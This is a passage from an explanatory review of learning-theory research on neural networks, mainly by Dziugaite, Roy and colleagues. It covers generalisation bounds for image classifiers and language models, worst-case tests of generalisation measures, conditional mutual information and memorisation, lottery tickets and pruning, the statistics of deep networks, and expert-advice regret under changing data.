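A bound also has to reflect the data, since the same network can generalise well from true labels and not at all from random ones. *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2025) builds on work by Buzaglo and colleagues, who studied networks with randomly drawn weights. Suppose we keep drawing networks until one fits all the training data. If a small "teacher" network could label everything perfectly, there is a reasonable chance of drawing a network equivalent to it, and the network that fits the data will probably generalise.

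For a teacher with 1,000 weights that each take one of 16 values, the penalty in the bound is at most 1,000 × ln 16, or about 2,773. Dividing this by 55,000 examples gives an error of about 5%. The network being trained can have many more weights than the teacher without changing this calculation much, because many settings of its weights compute the same function as the teacher.

Real data rarely have a perfect small teacher. Dziugaite and Roy therefore studied a "Gibbs posterior", which favours networks with low training error without requiring it to be zero. They showed that its error is not much more than any teacher's error plus a penalty for the teacher's size. This led them to define the complexity of a data source, C(ε), as the number of parameters in the smallest network whose error is within ε of the best possible.

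If that best error is zero, their bound is roughly ε + √(ε C(ε)/n) for n training examples, and one can choose the ε that makes it smallest. If C(ε) grows like ε^(−p), the two terms balance when ε^(p+1) is about 1/n, so the bound falls like n^(−1/(p+1)), a power law like the "scaling laws" that researchers have measured in real networks. For p = 9, a case that Dziugaite and Roy plotted in a seminar talk, ten times as much data reduces the bound by only about 21%.

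They also used the relationship in reverse. If measured error falls more slowly than the bound for a given p, the data must be more complex than that p implies. This inference depends on how well the Gibbs posterior models real training, because a poor training method could also slow improvement. The numerical evidence is also thin. In the talk they gave a bound of 37.4% for an MNIST teacher with three hidden units and an error of 14.5%, but the bound assumed that they could round the teacher's weights to 4 bits, which they had not tried. They noted that their bounds are tightest when the trained network is no larger than the teacher.

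### Bounds for language models

Other groups have since computed non-vacuous bounds for language models. If the possible models form a discrete list, the prior can give a single model a positive probability, and no noise is needed. The penalty is then the logarithm of one over that probability. With a prior that favours models with short descriptions, the penalty is roughly the size of the compressed model, so a model can have a useful bound if its compressed size is small relative to its training data.

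*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to the choice of a prompt, the instruction given to a model, while the model's weights stay fixed. Suppose someone uses 100 examples to pick a prompt of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If every sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is equally likely under the prior, the penalty is 20 × ln 50,000, or about 216. Even with no training mistakes, the bound on the error rate is at least 88%. If a better prior gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of one in ten, the penalty falls to 46 and the bound to about 37%, ignoring the small logarithmic terms.

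*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's loss in predicting the next token, using the number of features active inside the model instead of its number of parameters. Loss is measured in bits, and lower is better. GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, had a measured loss of 7.37 bits, while guessing evenly among all tokens scores 15.62. The bound was 14.84 bits with a calibration set of 200,000. With 32,000 it was 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, both bounds were non-vacuous, at 13.60 and 15.42 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

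These guarantees are real but weak. The guaranteed loss of 14.84 bits equals that of guessing evenly among about 29,000 tokens, while the measured loss corresponds to about 165. Researchers have also extended the approach to newer training methods. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, covers training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

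Even a tight bound on next-token prediction error would guarantee only average performance on text from the same source as the training text. A model could satisfy the bound and still fail on every example of a rare kind. It could also repeat common falsehoods, since the text it has to predict contains them.

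## What does learning theory still fail to explain about neural networks?

Most published generalisation bounds for neural networks are vacuous. Theorists often reply that someone could improve the constants, or that a bound is still useful if it rises and falls with the true error. For example, if making a network deeper makes it generalise worse, the bound should go up, even if it is above 100% both before and after the change. Roy and his co-authors ran thousands of experiments to test whether bounds follow the true error in this way, and found that the bounds often don't. They also proved that some promising kinds of bound fail in simple problems where theorists know that learning works.

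### Judging a theory by its worst failures

A "generalisation measure" is any number that is supposed to be higher for networks that generalise worse. Many are bounds with the constants left out. Jiang and colleagues had compared such measures across many trained networks and averaged the results. Dziugaite, Drouin, Roy and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages can hide systematic failure. Suppose a measure is always right in 95 comparisons and always wrong in five, and those five all involve a change of depth. Its average error is only 5%, but it may be useless for explaining how depth affects generalisation.

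They scored 24 measures by their worst case instead:

1. Choose two training set-ups that differ in one respect: learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, two standard collections of small images).
2. Train ten networks with each set-up, which gives 100 pairs of networks.
3. Discard differences in generalisation that are too small to distinguish from noise.
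4. Count how often the measure picks the wrong network as the one that generalises worse.
5. Repeat this for every pair of set-ups and take the highest error rate.

Over about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had a worst-case error rate of 100%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Each was wrong every time for at least one change of set-up.

The measures did best when the number of training examples changed, though some that depend on weight size rose with more data when they should have fallen. They did much worse when depth changed. Many failed in most of those comparisons, and a few based on PAC-Bayes did better in some. One of these did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Width could hardly be tested, because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

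The worst case is a severe standard, since a measure fails if it does badly in one comparison. Dziugaite and colleagues accepted that useful theories have limited scope, and they used the failures to find where each measure works. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of comparisons. The result rules out all 24 measures as general explanations, even for small image classifiers, but it does not show that they are worthless.

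A measure can also track generalisation without explaining it. For a simple linear classifier, one valid bound is proportional to the size of the learned weights. Doubling every weight doubles this bound without changing any predictions. The size of the weights is a by-product of the data and the training method, and the bound is informative only while that relationship holds.

Roy and his co-authors wrote that empirical work on generalisation had long been unsystematic and that, as a result, "claims of progress outpace actual progress".

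### Bounds on what a model reveals

Another approach starts from the idea that a model that reveals little about which examples it was trained on cannot have fitted their quirks. Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou made this precise with **conditional mutual information (CMI)**. In their setup, 2n examples are arranged in n pairs, and a coin flip for each pair decides which member the model is trained on. CMI is how much information the trained model gives about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It ranges from zero to n bits, and the average gap between training and true error is at most a constant times √(CMI/n).

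This approach has had some success with neural networks. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019), Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues studied a version of SGD that adds random noise at every step. They used some of the training data to forecast each step, so their bound only has to account for how far the remaining examples push training away from the forecast. That deviation is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the quantities in earlier bounds. This paper and a 2020 paper that applied the idea to CMI produced non-vacuous bounds for modern networks.

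Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, then asked whether such bounds could account for ordinary gradient descent, without the noise. They considered convex problems, in which any point where the loss is lowest in its neighbourhood is also lowest overall. With suitable settings, gradient descent's generalisation gap in these problems shrinks like 1/√n, however many parameters there are. Theorists had already proved this by showing that replacing one training example changes the result very little, but the information-theoretic bounds failed to reproduce it.

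In one of their examples, each data point is a list of 2n² numbers, where n is the number of training examples. All the numbers are zero except for a single 1 in a random position. Gradient descent in effect adds up the training examples and rescales the total. With 100 training examples there are 20,000 positions, so two examples rarely share one, and the non-zero weights identify almost exactly which examples were used. CMI is therefore close to its maximum of 100 bits, and the bound on the gap is about 2.4. The true gap is about 0.1, and no gap in this problem can exceed 2. With 10,000 examples the true gap falls to 0.01, but the bound stays at about 2.4.

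The 2022 paper gives a second example, in which adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help, even though noise hides information and had worked in Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds. Noise weak enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged does not hide the training data, and stronger noise changes the loss too much. This is true even if one chooses the amount of noise with full knowledge of the data source. Standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same example.

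The authors thought this "cast some doubt" on using Gaussian noise to study SGD in deep learning. That doubt should be modest, because their second example needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the amount of data, about 2 × 10³⁴ for 100 training examples, and they left open how far that number could be reduced. A worst-case proof also does not invalidate the non-vacuous bounds that researchers have computed for particular networks.

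### When accurate learning requires memorisation

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), which won a best paper award at ICML 2024, proves a similar result for every accurate learning method, not only gradient descent. A learner generally needs about 1/ε² examples to bring its expected loss within ε of the best possible. The paper constructs a convex problem in which any learner this accurate has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² for some data source. A learner that uses no more data than it needs therefore reveals a constant fraction of its training set, and its CMI bound is vacuous even though it learns well.

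If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed bowl, both rates improve to 1/ε. Cutting the target error from 0.1 to 0.01 then requires about ten times as many examples and ten times as much memorisation, whereas both rise a hundredfold in the general case.

The authors used a game to show that this information identifies training examples. An adversary who knows the data source sees the trained model and one example, and has to say whether the example was in the training set. The adversary must almost never mistake a new example for a training example. In their problem, an efficient adversary can still recognise on the order of 1/ε² training examples. The learner has to find the average direction of the data and can estimate it only from its training examples, so an accurate answer is slightly more aligned with those examples than with new ones.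 In enough dimensions, the adversary can detect this difference.

"Memorising" here means that someone can tell that an example was used, which is weaker than recovering the example from the model. The theorem also concerns the hardest data sources in very high dimensions. And a learner with far more data than it needs can ignore most of it, so the memorised share of a large dataset can be small.

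Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, looked for the error level below which a learner must memorise some of its data. For several standard ways of measuring distance, including the ordinary one, they found that this level is close to the lowest error a differentially private learner can reach. Learners that accept a larger error can be private and need not memorise any examples. At errors somewhat below that limit, any learner that uses data efficiently must memorise a constant fraction of it.

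For instance, with 10,000 examples and a million parameters, the best achievable excess error is about 0.01, while private learners reach about 0.1. In the hardest problems, a learner with an excess error of 0.02 must memorise about 1/0.02² = 2,500 examples. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

This sharp divide does not extend to all learning. One exception is learning a cutoff on a line, where numbers above the cutoff have one label and numbers below it have the other. No differentially private method can learn this in general, but Voitovych and colleagues showed that an adversary can trace at most a small share of a large training set. It is therefore unclear how much real neural networks need to memorise, since their training problems are neither convex nor designed to be as hard as possible.

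### Lottery tickets and the early phase of training

Roy has also worked on experiments that uncovered regularities for theory to explain. SGD goes through the training examples in random order, so two runs from the same starting weights end at different weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much this randomness matters:

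1. Train a network for some number of steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies, with the examples in different random orders.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights in 30 different proportions and measure the error of each mixture.
4. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error found.

If the copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst mixture has an error of 9%, this "barrier" is half a percentage point. The authors called a network stable if the barrier was below two percentage points. The two copies are then linearly mode connected, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits to this paper. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) examines the same property in attention, a central component of language models.

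When they copied the networks before any training, only a small one for handwritten digits was stable. For the larger networks, some mixtures of two good solutions did no better than random guessing. But all the larger networks became stable fairly early in training, as the middle column below shows.

| Network | Full network stable after | Sparse subnetwork stable after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3% of training | 0.8% of training |
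| VGG-16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% | 3.5% |

This helped make sense of mixed results on the **lottery ticket hypothesis**, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's earlier proposal that a large network contains, from the start, a much smaller subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. To find one, they trained the full network, pruned the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. This worked for small networks but not for larger ones. A ResNet-50 subnetwork found this way was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network.

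Frankle and colleagues instead reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, and the subnetworks of the larger networks then reached full accuracy too. At the extreme levels of pruning they focused on, subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. This strong connection does not show that stability causes accuracy, and for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the two appeared together only over part of the range of pruning levels.

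Finding a lottery ticket requires training the full network first, so it does not by itself reduce the computation needed for training. Several groups had therefore proposed ways to prune networks before training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared three of these methods, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, with removing the smallest starting weights. All four generally beat random pruning but fell short of pruning after training. In VGG-16, the best of them could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 93% for pruning after training.

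The researchers then tested whether the methods were choosing the right weights. When they randomly shuffled which weights were removed within each layer, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new starting values for the remaining weights didn't affect accuracy either. Of the methods' choices, only the number of weights removed from each layer mattered, although SNIP's inventors had said it identified important connections. GraSP did equally well when the researchers reversed its ranking and removed the weights it rated most important.

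Pruning after training does depend on the particular weights, and SNIP, SynFlow and the simple method all improved when the authors applied them later in training. The difficulty therefore seems to be pruning at the start, but the authors did not find out why. The information needed to pick the right weights may not be available until training has begun, or it may be available but nobody has found the right signal.

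### Depth as well as width

Much of the theory of neural networks assumes infinite width and a fixed number of layers. Before training, when the weights are random, the outputs of such a network follow a Gaussian distribution. This simplifies the mathematics, but the approximation gets worse as a network of a given width gets deeper.

In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li, Nica and Roy (2021) studied a simple form of residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, as depth and width grow together in a fixed ratio. The output is roughly a Gaussian multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is also Gaussian. In a variant with 100 layers of 100 units, this factor is between about 0.27 and 1.2 for two thirds of random starts, whereas the infinite-width theory fixes it at 1. The infinite-width theory also predicts that the outputs are independent, but here they are dependent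 because they all share the same factor.

Simulations of finite networks matched the new theory closely, and the two theories differed noticeably even in networks ten times as wide as they were deep. The result for standard residual networks relies on an unproved conjecture, but the result for the variant does not. A follow-up, *The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022), described how the relationship between inputs changes randomly from layer to layer. Both papers describe networks before training, so they cannot explain why training finds weights that generalise.

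### When the data change

The bounds discussed so far assume i.i.d. data, so a classifier trained on daytime photographs could have an excellent bound and still fail at night. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020) wrote in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption* that it is impossible to be sure a pattern of dependence in past data will continue, and that guarantees "may fail in practice if the assumed dependency does not hold".

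They studied a forecaster who follows the advice of N experts over T rounds. The forecaster's **regret** is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. Theorists had mostly considered either i.i.d. data or an adversary who picks the data to maximise regret. A standard method called Hedge, which favours experts with good records, is optimal in both cases.

The authors allowed the data source to change from round to round within limits. Let N₀ be the number of experts who could be best in some round, and Δ the smallest margin by which the others fall behind. Up to a constant factor, the best guarantee is

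√(T ln N₀) + (ln N)/Δ

With N = 1,000 experts, T = 10,000 rounds, N₀ = 2 experts who could be best and a margin of Δ = 0.1, this is about 83 + 69 = 152. The usual form of Hedge grows like √(T ln N), which is about 263 here. The paper shows that this form is suboptimal between the two extremes, and gives a new method that achieves the best rate without knowing N₀ or Δ in advance.

This guarantee holds even if the data change, but low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best expert, and all the experts may be bad. The guarantee is also weak for an agent, whose actions affect what happens next, because regret is measured only in the situations that arose. A chess program that gives away its queen early could still have low regret in the moves that follow, because those moves are compared only with other moves in the same losing positions.

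These limits do not show whether AI systems are dangerous, because a network with a vacuous bound can work very well and a tight bound does not prevent harmful use. The papers contain little about such consequences. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), which Roy co-wrote, includes a short statement that the work's long-term effects on society "may be positive, negative or both", depending on how and where people use the methods that benefit from it.
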